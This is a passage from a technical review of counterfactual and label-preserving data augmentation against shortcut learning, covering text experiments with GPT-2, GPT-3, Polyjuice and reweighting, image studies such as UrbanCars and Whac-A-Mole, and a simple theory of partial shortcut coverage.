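These filters also limit which shortcuts the data can break. The pair about the doctors and the lawyer has complete word overlap, so the first filter would probably discard it. A filtering model that relied on overlap would wrongly predict entailment for the pair and reject it too.

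*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses a dictionary instead of a generator. Its program replaces words that determine a review's sentiment with antonyms and reverses the label, so a book that "sounded boring" becomes one that "sounded interesting". To find these words, the program removes a candidate word from a sentence and looks for a sentence with the opposite label whose remaining words mean nearly the same thing. On film reviews it selected 32 words, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them.

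In the Kindle book reviews, "free" was a shortcut because it occurred mostly in negative reviews. A linear classifier gave it a weight of −1.41. After training with the antonym edits, the weight was −0.92, so the shortcut was weaker but still present.

Howard and colleagues allowed much larger changes. They used two versions of GPT-2, one fine-tuned only on positive film reviews and one only on negative ones. For each original sentence, the version with the opposite sentiment wrote a new one that had to contain the same main nouns. In one example, the original sentence was about a player who had to rent a Dreamcast but couldn't wait to buy the game for another console. Wang and Culotta's program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the sentence positive. GPT-2 kept the opening and ended with "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

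### How often the labels are right

To check GPT-3's edits, Chen and colleagues had three annotators label each of 510 edited pairs without seeing the originals. The majority label matched the target label for 83.1 per cent of the pairs, compared with 82.6 per cent for the SNLI edits that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected from crowdworkers. With a sample of this size, the difference could be due to chance.

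GPT-3 did better than crowdworkers on some label changes and worse on others, which the averages don't show. It succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time at turning a contradiction into an entailment, compared with 82.3 per cent for crowdworkers. Its success rate fell to 76.2 per cent for turning a neutral pair into a contradiction, where crowdworkers reached 86.1 per cent. Crowdworkers often made contradictions clear by adding a negation word, a known shortcut. The DISCO filter prevented this, so avoiding the shortcut may have caused some of DISCO's label errors.

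Smaller generators did much worse. Howard and colleagues judged 50 sentences from each of several methods without knowing which method had produced them. The intended sentiment was present in only 46 per cent of GPT-2's better rewrites, 28 per cent of Wang and Culotta's antonym edits and 24 per cent of edits from Yang and colleagues' word-replacement program. The judges counted ungrammatical sentences as failures, so these figures understate how many labels were right.

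GPT-2 and GPT-3 are several generations old, and current models presumably follow such instructions better. Their output still needs checking, though, and in 2025 Román Jaimes used a panel of language models to filter his edits.

Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, tested whether a small number of human labels could replace a complete human check. They generated edits with Polyjuice, which makes eight kinds of change, such as negation, insertion and shuffled phrases. People labelled 100 edited film-review sentences, and a second classifier trained on these labelled another 900, which gave 1,000 edits for training.

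This second classifier takes the original sentence and its label as input along with the edited sentence, so it can learn how an edit affects the label. For example, inserting "supposed to be" into "This movie is great" usually makes a positive sentence negative. A classifier given only the edited sentence could label it positive because "great" is still there.

Balashankar and colleagues also tried simpler ways of labelling the edits. The table gives the resulting error rates, in per cent, on reviews and tweets from outside the training data.

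| Labels for the 1,000 edits | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No edits added | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Same label as the original, reversed for negations | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| Label predicted by the original classifier | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Label predicted from the pair | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| The same, with edits chosen for the classifier's uncertainty | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

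The two simplest methods did not help, and assuming an unchanged label did some harm. The original classifier's labels were useless because a classifier that relies on a shortcut will use it to label the edited sentences too, and training on those labels reinforces the mistake. Labels predicted from the pair reduced the error on all four datasets. On new Polyjuice edits, they worked about as well as human labels for all 1,000 examples.

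### More examples, or different ones

Chen and colleagues compared DISCO with larger and smaller sets of added data by training RoBERTa-large on each. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The middle column of results is the unweighted average over seven robustness tests, including HANS.

| Training data | Number of examples | Average of seven tests | HANS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random part of SNLI | 100,000 | 74.8 | 65.8 |
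| The same, with crowdworkers' edits | 108,330 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| The same, with DISCO | 165,418 | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.9 | 70.7 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 75.9 | 73.1 |
| All of SNLI, with Z-aug | 1,142,475 | 79.1 | 68.3 |

DISCO improved the average by about 5 points (the paper reports 6.5, which does not match its individual results). Training on DISCO alone worked as well as adding it to 100,000 ordinary pairs. The number of examples was not decisive, since Z-aug, another generated dataset, added almost 600,000 examples to SNLI but reached a slightly lower average.

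It is harder to say whether GPT-3's edits were better than crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' set was about an eighth of the size of DISCO's and produced 3 of the 5 points, so DISCO's main advantage may have been that GPT-3 could write more edits. GPT-3's edits also repeated much less wording than the human ones, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the two sets at equal size. They also did not test the ambiguous SNLI pairs without the edits, so some of the improvement may come from choosing those pairs.

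DISCO's gain on HANS was small. Its edits change only the premise, which works against shortcuts in the hypothesis. But the overlap shortcut depends on both sentences, and the filter removed many of the pairs that would have contradicted it. Coverage therefore matters for model-written edits too. WANLI, a dataset of 102,885 pairs that GPT-3 wrote from scratch and people labelled, shows the opposite pattern. A model trained on it scored 89.4 per cent on HANS but only 65.6 per cent on a test of hypothesis-only shortcuts, compared with 82.0 per cent for a model trained on the random part of SNLI.

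Model-written data can also make results worse. Adding 92,457 examples from a generator called Tailor lowered the average from 74.8 to 67.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues point out that Tailor, unlike DISCO, does not aim its edits at a particular label and can make only a fixed set of changes.

Z-aug relies on a statistical filter that does not require anyone to name the shortcut. It comes from *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, by Wu and colleagues (2022). As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method learns to generate unbiased examples and then removes biased ones by means of a z-statistic, a standard measure of how far a proportion departs from chance. Suppose that a feature occurs in n examples, that a share p of these has a certain label, and that chance would give p₀. The usual formula is

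z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For SNLI's three labels, p₀ is about 1/3. The phrase "nobody is", which almost always appears with the contradiction label, has a z of about 60. "In the" has a z of about 52, although only 42 per cent of its appearances have that label. The score that Román Jaimes used separates the two phrases much more clearly. A z-statistic increases with the number of appearances, so a filter based on it treats a weak correlation in a very common phrase as almost as serious as a strong one in a rare phrase. Such a filter can also detect only features that a program can count. With Z-aug, accuracy on HANS fell from 73.1 to 68.3 per cent.

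Adding more examples from a single method also soon helped less. Wang and Culotta had people choose the words to replace, and accuracy levelled off after about 100 words. Later words were rare and often occurred in sentences the program had already changed for another word, so they produced few new examples.

Howard and colleagues increased their GPT-2 rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489. Accuracy kept rising on film reviews that experts had edited, but it levelled off on Amazon product reviews. The researchers suspect the classifier was overfitting to film reviews. Crowdworkers' edits produced the same pattern, even though GPT-2 was free to change far more of each sentence.

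In Balashankar and colleagues' results, the first 100 of 1,000 added edits brought more than four fifths of the improvement. Averaged over Polyjuice's eight kinds of change, the error on edited sentences was 19.2 per cent without added edits, 5.0 per cent with only the 100 human-labelled edits, and 1.9 per cent with all 1,000.

They also tested transfer by leaving one kind of change out of the added data and testing on it. The average error was 9.4 per cent, so a little over half of the improvement remained. The error was only 5.0 per cent for insertions, perhaps because the training data still included deletions, but it was 11.2 per cent for negation, compared with 2.2 per cent when the training data included negation. More examples of the other seven kinds would probably not have closed that gap.

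### When edits only partly remove the shortcut

A rewrite can have the right label and still leave some of the shortcut in place. Feder, Wald and colleagues studied this problem in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), using edits that preserve the label. Their main example is clinical notes. A hospital may send patients with certain conditions to certain doctors, so a model can learn to recognise a doctor's writing style instead of the condition. To counter this, they rewrite each note as other doctors would have written it.

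A model that simply imitates a doctor's notes may copy their content as well as their style. If the doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, the model may add blood pressure readings to a note about a patient who never had them. Feder and colleagues therefore imitated only notes about patients with similar medication and test results.

To measure the effect of imperfect rewrites, they ran a simulation in which they knew the perfect rewrite. Each example was a list of numbers, of which ten carried the intended feature and 300 carried a shortcut with eight possible values. A perfect rewrite would move the 300 numbers all the way from the average for one shortcut value to the average for another. A corrupted rewrite moved them only part of the way, and λ was the average fraction of that distance they moved.

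The alternative to added data was reweighting, which counts rare combinations of label and shortcut more heavily. An example with label y and shortcut value c receives the weight

w = P(y)P(c) / P(y, c)

With unlimited data, reweighting the examples removes the correlation between shortcut and label without any artificial examples. With limited data, it can depend heavily on the few examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, two equally common labels and two equally common shortcut values, and the shortcut predicts the correct label for 99 per cent of the examples. Each of the 10 conflicting examples gets a weight of 50, so together they make up half of the total weight.

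With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, even edits with λ = 0.2, which moved only a fifth of the way, did better than reweighting. With more training data, reweighting overtook them because its accuracy kept rising while the edits' accuracy levelled off. Edits with λ = 0.3 stayed ahead of reweighting up to the largest training set, about 2,000 examples, where they reached 84.9 per cent accuracy. A classifier that saw only the intended feature scored 93.4 per cent.

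Feder and colleagues' theory explains this levelling off. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a model on data without the correlation is at most its error on the augmented training data plus

√(log(1/δ) / N) + D + R

Here N is the number of original examples, D is the average distance between the generated examples and perfect ones, and R is a remainder that disappears when the edits are accurate. More data shrinks the first term, but D stays the same as long as the edits have the same flaw. The corresponding bound for reweighting has no term like D. The terms it adds to the weighted training error shrink towards zero as N grows, though more slowly when the label and the shortcut are closely linked.

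This gives one reason why adding data stops helping, and it suggests that past a certain point, better edits help more than additional ones. The crossing point is specific to the simulation. All the corrupted edits had correct labels and fell short in the same direction, whereas a language model can also change the label, add false details or leave the shortcut untouched in some examples. Reweighting also requires a shortcut label on every example and at least some conflict examples.

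### Whether natural wording matters

Fluency seems to matter little, but correct labels matter a good deal. The best evidence on fluency comes from Howard and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa with 2,203 edits from each of five sources and averaged 30 runs. They measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent.

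| Source of the edits | Perplexity | Intended sentiment | Film reviews edited by experts | Tweets | Amazon reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No edits | – | – | 86.9 | 77.9 | 90.4 |
| Word replacement, Yang and colleagues | 29.1 | 24% | 86.7 | 77.0 | 90.0 |
| Antonyms, Wang and Culotta | 65.6 | 28% | 89.4 | 77.6 | 91.0 |
| GPT-2, keeping the first word | 14.1 | 40% | 88.2 | 78.9 | 91.8 |
| GPT-2, keeping a neutral opening | 12.7 | 46% | 90.0 | 78.7 | 91.9 |
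| Crowdworkers | 19.3 | not measured | 92.8 | 80.3 | 91.9 |

GPT-2's rewrites were more fluent than the word replacements and mostly gave better results. They also had the intended sentiment more often, so this comparison cannot show which property helped. The two word-replacement methods are a better test because their label accuracy was almost the same. Wang and Culotta's antonyms had more than twice the perplexity of Yang and colleagues' edits, but gave higher accuracy on six of the eight test sets, including all three in the table. The crowdworkers' edits were also less fluent than GPT-2's by this measure, but gave at least as high accuracy on all three.

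When Howard and colleagues let GPT-2 write without having to include the original's nouns, perplexity fell to 4.6, making this the most fluent text. But accuracy was lower than with the constrained rewrites on every test set except ordinary IMDb reviews. The sentences were new reviews with the opposite sentiment, so the classifier could no longer learn from them which words could stay the same while the label changed. They were also the least varied, and repetitive text often has low perplexity.

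In a set of 1,000 restaurant reviews, Feder and colleagues created a correlation between the rating and whether the review mentioned the food. They then had GPT-4 rewrite reviews in the style of other reviews. When those other reviews were chosen at random, adding 1,000 rewrites lowered accuracy on reviews without the correlation from 64 to 62 per cent. When they had the same rating as the review being rewritten, adding 926 rewrites raised accuracy to 70 per cent. GPT-4 wrote both sets, so fluency is unlikely to explain the difference. A randomly chosen review may have a different rating from the one being rewritten, which could make the rewrite's label wrong.

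A third set, based on reviews with the same ratings but a different value of the shortcut, gave 75 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for reweighting. It contained 2,537 rewrites, so its size may have helped.

This experiment is limited as evidence about wording because the classifier only counted words, ignoring their order, and so could not detect bad grammar. The same is true of Wang and Culotta's main experiment, which compared antonym edits with crowdworkers' edits of the same 1,707 film reviews. Using words chosen by people, the antonym edits raised accuracy on human-edited reviews from 61.5 to 85.7 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for crowdworkers' edits.

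That near tie disappeared when Wang and Culotta cut every training set to the size of the original. The antonym edits then gave 78.7 per cent on edited reviews and 70.1 on ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers' edits gave 84.8 and 80.7. Cutting the sets changed the antonym results by 7 points on both tests, though Wang and Culotta call the effect minor. Since the classifier ignored grammar, the crowdworkers' advantage must have come from their choice of words, the range of their changes or their more reliable labels.

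In another experiment, Feder and colleagues added vector representations, the lists of numbers a language model uses to encode text, instead of written examples. They calculated how a change of doctor shifts a clinical note's vector and applied that shift to other notes. On notes from other hospitals, this raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 in predicting conditions. Together with Min and colleagues' awkward but effective swaps, these results make it unlikely that fluent wording is necessary. A small benefit is still possible, because no study here varied only the fluency of a fixed set of edits.

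Balashankar and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of label accuracy. They tested different labelling methods on 1,000 edits from the same generator, and the method determined whether the edits helped at all. Howard and colleagues' GPT-2 edits improved accuracy even though fewer than half had the intended sentiment. This may be because some of the failures were ungrammatical rather than mislabelled, and because the correct original reviews still made up most of the training data. How much labelling error a dataset can tolerate also depends on the strength of the shortcut.

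Resemblance to real data is the hardest property to isolate. Chen and colleagues tested a model on pairs of original and edited examples, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both right. Adding DISCO to WANLI raised the share of correct pairs from 30.5 to 64.9 per cent on crowdworkers' edits of SNLI, but only from 42.1 to 42.8 per cent on pairs made from WANLI. DISCO's examples also come from SNLI, so they helped where the test resembled them. The tests may also differ in difficulty, but the size of the gap suggests that edited examples are most useful for text like their source.

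Some of GPT-2's success may have a similar cause. Both versions of GPT-2 had been fine-tuned on film-review sentences from SST-2, including the sentences used for one of the tests. Accuracy on SST-2 was 92.0 per cent with GPT-2's edits and 91.0 per cent with crowdworkers' edits, although the crowdworkers' edits were better on most other tests. Howard and colleagues think it unlikely that the classifier saw SST-2 sentences directly, but it may well have learned their style.

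Even realistic examples may share a recognisable style that becomes a new shortcut, a risk that experiments with images can test more directly.

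## Image experiments with several shortcuts at once

Photographs suit label-preserving edits because a program can replace the background or add a watermark without changing the object. Researchers can also put several shortcuts into the same image and control each one separately. This lets them test what happens when edited examples break only one of them, and whether the artificial look of the edits can itself mislead a model.

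### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning about transfer in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, and distorted the training images with blur, rotation, low contrast or noise. These distortions are not shortcuts, because they do not predict the label, but the experiment shows whether a network that has learned to cope with one kind of change can cope with another.

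Networks trained on a single distortion recognised objects under that distortion better than people did, but they did much worse on other distortions, even similar ones. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and the two look similar to people. A network trained on either scored close to chance on the other.

Training on more kinds of images did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on every kind of image except one, leaving out uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both handled the eight kinds they had trained on, but scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the noise left out of their training. Guessing would give about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent.

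### When reducing one shortcut strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut sometimes increased its reliance on another, which is worse than having no effect on it.

The task in their dataset, UrbanCars, is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto a background and placed an object beside it. An urban car usually appears on a street with a fire hydrant or a stop sign, and a country car on a rural road with a cow or a horse. The background and the object each match the car in 95 per cent of the training images, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25 per cent. The appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 8,000 training images, so this amounts to 20 images.

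The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost, compared with ordinary test images, when one or both shortcuts were misleading. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs labels for the shortcuts so that it can give more weight in training to whichever group has the highest error.

| Training method | Shortcut labels used | Ordinary accuracy | Loss, background misleads | Loss, object misleads | Loss, both mislead |
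|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | none | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for only one shortcut, group DRO reduced that shortcut's effect but more than doubled the effect of the other. It also reduced the loss on the hardest images, where both shortcuts mislead, while results on some easier images got worse. Using labels for both shortcuts avoided this trade-off but lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points.

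Some methods try to do without shortcut labels by assuming that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut. On UrbanCars, the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background 83 per cent of the time and the object 61 per cent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 per cent. One such method, EIIL, therefore treated the background as the main shortcut when it used the network from the first pass. A misleading background then lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and a misleading object lowered it by 24.7. When EIIL used the network from the second pass, it treated the object as the main shortcut, and the drops were 21.5 points for a misleading background and 6.8 for a misleading object.

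Li and colleagues also looked for this effect in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They found that many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark in the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. When they put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Larger networks trained on far more data lost less accuracy, but all the networks they tested lost some.

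They then retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at three shortcuts. The watermark augmentation adds the watermark to random images, the texture augmentation repaints images in other styles, and the background augmentation changes the background. The table shows how much accuracy falls when a test image has a watermark, an altered texture or a mismatched background. The last column shows how many points a watermark adds to accuracy on cartons, where a smaller number is better.

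| Augmentation | Loss, watermark | Loss, texture | Loss, background | Gain on cartons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 | 30 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 | 14 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 | 36 |
| Background | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 | 36 |

Each augmentation helped most with its own shortcut. The increases for other shortcuts were small, usually half a point or less. The carton figure rose more, from 30 to 36 points, but this amounts to only three photographs because ImageNet has 50 test images per category. On UrbanCars, one augmentation method removed the loss from a misleading object and only slightly raised the loss from a misleading background, from 15.3 to 16.0 points. These results are therefore better evidence that augmenting against one shortcut does not fix others than that it makes them much worse.

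Augmentations can also interfere with each other. Repainting an image may leave the watermark intact or even make it more noticeable. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, gives each augmentation a separate last layer. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test image contains and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the losses to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, with ordinary accuracy at 96.7 per cent. On ImageNet, a single last layer trained on all the augmentations did worse than the ensemble on four of the five measures. But Last Layer Ensemble still requires someone to know every shortcut and to have an augmentation for each.

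*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that evaluations usually have the same limitation. A test for a known shortcut can show that a model avoids it, but the model may have switched to an untested one. How shortcuts interact also remained unclear. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes another method for several shortcuts, suggests that a weak shortcut may reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves the question to future work.

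### A theory of partial coverage

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when fixing one shortcut makes some images harder. It is a recent single-author preprint, and its theory concerns a highly simplified model. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs, design and run the experiments, and write the text. An AI model also checked the proofs for errors, and Alavi reports reviewing all the AI-assisted work. The central rule is simple enough to check by hand, but the experiments need independent replication.

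In Alavi's model, an image contains one cue from the intended feature and one from each shortcut. Each cue points to one of two labels. If a cue points to the correct label in a share u of the training images, its weight is

ln(u / (1 − u))

A shortcut that is right 95 per cent of the time has odds of 19 to 1, so its weight is ln 19, or 2.94. A cue that is right half the time has a weight of zero. If the cues are independent given the label, their odds multiply and their weights add. With unlimited data, logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, learns these weights once the cues are on the same scale. It classifies a group of images correctly if the weights for the true label add up to more than the weights against it. The difference between the two sums is the group's margin.

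Covering a shortcut means giving it a random value in every training image while leaving everything else unchanged. The shortcut's weight falls to zero and the other weights stay the same.

Suppose the intended feature is right in 90 per cent of the training images, perhaps because some pictures are unclear. Its weight is then 2.20. Shortcut A is right in 95 per cent and has a weight of 2.94, and shortcut B is right in 80 per cent and has a weight of 1.39. The table shows the margins for images in which the intended feature is right. If a group's margin is negative, the model gets every image in that group wrong.

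| Test images | Nothing covered | B covered | A covered | Both covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only A misleads | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only B misleads | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

With nothing covered, the model correctly classifies images in which only A misleads, because B helps the intended feature outweigh A: 2.20 + 1.39 − 2.94 = 0.64. Covering B removes that help and lowers the margin to −0.75. A's weight is still 2.94, so the model relies on A no more than before, but the intended feature can't outweigh A alone. In general, if the model classifies a group correctly, covering a shortcut makes it misclassify that group when the shortcut pointed to the correct label there and the group's margin was no larger than the shortcut's weight.

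The worst margin still improves, from −2.13 to −0.75. This is the margin on images where every uncovered shortcut points to the wrong class, and it equals the intended feature's weight minus the weights of those shortcuts. Covering another shortcut removes one of the subtracted weights, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall. This guarantee does not extend to covering intended features, which Joshi and He's partial edits could train a model to ignore.

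Covering A alone is enough for the model to classify every group correctly, because the intended feature's weight of 2.20 exceeds B's 1.39. Not every shortcut needs to be covered, then, if the intended feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. It is best to cover the shortcut with the largest weight first.

Ordinary accuracy would be a bad guide to that choice. On data like the training set, the model in this example gets 96.7 per cent right with nothing covered, 95 per cent with B covered and 90 per cent with A covered. Someone looking only at those numbers would cover B, although covering A is what fixes the model.

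The theory assumes that every training image is edited, but most augmentation adds edited images to the originals. If half the images keep their original value of A and half receive a random one, A still matches the label in 72.5 per cent of images and has a weight of 0.97. When both shortcuts mislead, the margin is then −0.16, so the prediction is narrowly wrong. Pairing each image with a copy that has the opposite value of A would reduce the weight to zero. In Alavi's simulations, editing only half of the data also made the Whac-a-Mole effect rarer, and only 35 per cent of the predicted losses occurred.

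### How many wrongly labelled edits a model can tolerate

An edit that is supposed to change only a shortcut may change the object too. If a program replaces the background and accidentally turns a waterbird into a landbird, the old label is wrong. Let δ be the share of such edits among the training images. They reduce the share of images in which the intended feature agrees with the label from p to

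p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

Better coverage of the shortcuts leaves more room for wrongly labelled edits. When only A is covered in the example, the intended feature must still be right more often than B. Its share of correct cases is 0.9 − 0.8δ, where δ is the fraction of edits with wrong labels. This share must stay above 0.8, so fewer than 12.5 per cent of the edits can be wrongly labelled. When both shortcuts are covered, the share only has to stay above 0.5, so the limit rises to 50 per cent.

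The tolerance for wrong edits is smaller when one class is rare, because the model is already biased towards the common class. It can vanish when a shortcut that the edits don't cover always predicts the label in the training data. Suppose a watermark always matches the label, and an edit puts a landbird into a picture with a waterbird's label and watermark. A classifier that ignores the background and fits this picture will misclassify every landbird that has a waterbird's watermark. In one simulation, a single wrong edit among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Adding one real image with a misleading watermark makes the classifier give the bird some weight again, and penalizing large weights restores some tolerance.

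### Tests on bird photographs

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a semi-transparent watermark. In training, the background matched the bird in 95 per cent of the images, and the watermark matched it in 90 per cent. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

Worst-group accuracy was 66.5 per cent with nothing covered, 85.8 with only the watermark covered, 93.4 with only the background covered and 98.2 with both covered. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose with each shortcut covered, and covering the background, the stronger shortcut, helped more.

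As predicted, covering one shortcut also lowered accuracy on images where only the other shortcut misleads. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, and covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent. These losses are much smaller than the gains for the worst group.

Mislabelled edits did far more damage. Alavi pasted a bird of the other class into some images and kept the old label. When the edits covered only the background, 5 per cent of such images reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent, below the 66.5 per cent of a network trained without edits. Training until the network fitted every edited image reduced it further, to 47.2 per cent. The mislabelled images did less harm to networks trained with edits that covered both shortcuts.

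The theory had not predicted this drop. Before the experiment, Alavi calculated tolerances of 10 per cent with the background covered and 50 per cent with both covered, but did not allow for unequal class sizes. The rarer class makes up 21 per cent of the images, and correcting for this gives tolerances of 3 and 21 per cent. The corrected figures match the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

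A common training technique, used in Alavi's method, made the damage worse. It penalizes the network for making different predictions for an image and its edited version. If the edit has replaced the bird, this penalty trains the network to ignore the bird. With both shortcuts covered and 10 per cent of the edits wrong, worst-group accuracy was 85.9 per cent with the penalty and 96.9 per cent without it.

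These results are a strong reason to check a sample of edits by hand. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, tries a list of candidate edits and measures how much each one changes the network's score, compared with harmless edits such as a slight crop. It then audits a random sample of each kind of edit and discards the kinds that often change the object. It retrains the network on the rest and repeats these steps until no edit has a noticeable effect. On the bird photographs, all 50 sampled bird swaps failed the audit, so PEEL discarded bird swaps and reached 98.2 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent without the audit.

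The audit also gives an upper bound on how often the network will be wrong on correctly edited images. Apart from allowances for sampling error, the bound is the error rate on ordinary images plus

(share of accepted edits that change the prediction) / (1 − share of accepted edits that are wrong)

On the bird photographs, the bound was 7.8 to 8.9 per cent, compared with a measured error of 1.6 to 1.8 per cent. The bound applies only to the kinds of edit someone has tried, and it assumes that the filter does not reject the good edits most likely to mislead the network.

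### Four shortcuts, then eight

A harder test used small photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each matched the label in 95 per cent of the training images. Alavi trained a smaller network from scratch for each of the 16 choices of which shortcuts to cover.

With no shortcuts covered, the network scored 99.2 per cent on ordinary test images and 0.0 per cent on the worst group. With all four covered, it scored 70.9 per cent on the worst group, close to the limit of about 73 per cent that the animals alone supported. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when a newly covered shortcut had been counteracting another that misled the network. The theory correctly predicted the direction of 97.6 per cent of the statistically significant changes.

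Two of the linear model's predictions did not hold. Accuracy should have stayed the same on images whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already, but it fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this drop to images in which the network could not recognise the animal and had relied on the remaining shortcuts to get the right answer. Accuracy also fell gradually as more edits were wrongly labelled, from 73.3 to 54.7 per cent when 30 per cent were wrong, rather than dropping at a sharp threshold as the linear model predicted.

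Retraining only the last layer reached 95.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs but 19.0 per cent on the cats and dogs, where the network had no pretraining to help it recognise the animals.

Alavi then added four more shortcuts but covered only the original four. On images where only the new shortcuts were misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. It dropped significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and rose in none. Covering four shortcuts did not protect against the others, much as training on one kind of noise did not protect against another in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment.

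Having many shortcuts also made them harder to find. A natural test is to change one and see whether the network's prediction changes. With eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the prediction because the other seven still indicated the same answer, and this test found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the network's score instead revealed all eight.

### Edits from an image generator

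The experiments so far used exact edits, which were possible because the researchers had built the images from separate parts. In ordinary photographs, a program has to find the shortcut and then repaint it. Alavi automated both steps. AI models describe the images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, compare them with images it classifies with high confidence, and suggest what differs, such as the background. An image generator then repaints that part, and another model checks the result.

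The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the exact edits, the system still had to identify the shortcut from the network's mistakes, but it could choose from ready-made edits for that dataset. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities; the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In Spawrious, the shortcut is the location.

| Dataset | Standard training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
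|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds with background and watermark | 66.5 | 78.9 | 98.0 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | 42.8 | – |
| Spawrious, each class mostly in one location | 55.1 | 73.2 | – |
| Spawrious, classes sharing several locations | 34.1 | 46.5 | – |

Generated edits improved accuracy on five of the six datasets but did much worse than exact edits where Alavi could compare the two. The system usually identified the right shortcut, so the main weakness was the image generator. It damaged the object in at most 0.3 per cent of the edits but often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted edits changed the true background from land to water or the reverse. In the linear model, making such a change in 14 per cent of the training images would lower a weight of 2.94 only to about 1.54.

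As in Feder and colleagues' simulation of incomplete edits, more images from the same generator would not solve the problem if most of them kept the original kind of background. Automatically checking that the object is intact would not solve it either, because an edit that changes nothing would pass.

On CelebA, the failure had a different cause. In one run, the audit rejected the edit that changed gender, and the system kept an edit that changed beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs, the system kept no edits, so the network was no better than one trained without them.

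Alavi also tried an adversary, a second network that learned to edit images. It often painted over the object, and a model meant to reject such images accepted 79 to 92 per cent of them. This method never clearly improved on standard training.

The result was more modest in a small language experiment, in which Alavi trained a model on MNLI with 12 kinds of automatic rewriting and tested it on HANS. Accuracy was 64.7 per cent with all 12 kinds, 62.8 with the kinds the system selected, and 59.0 with standard training. Selecting among rewrites may not be worthwhile when they are safe and easy to produce.

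### When the artificial look becomes the shortcut

Generated images can introduce a shortcut even when they show the right object on the right background. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2024) point out in *From Fake to Real* that image generators leave traces a network can detect. If these traces correlate with the label, the network can learn to predict the label from them.

Suppose a dataset has 950 real photographs of waterbirds on water and 50 of landbirds on water. Adding 900 generated images of landbirds on water gives each class 950 images, so water no longer predicts the label. But every generated image with water shows a landbird, while 95 per cent of the real ones show a waterbird. A network that can distinguish real images from generated ones can learn that real water means waterbird and generated water means landbird. It would classify most of the training images correctly without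 using any features of the birds, and it would still rely on the background when tested on real photographs.

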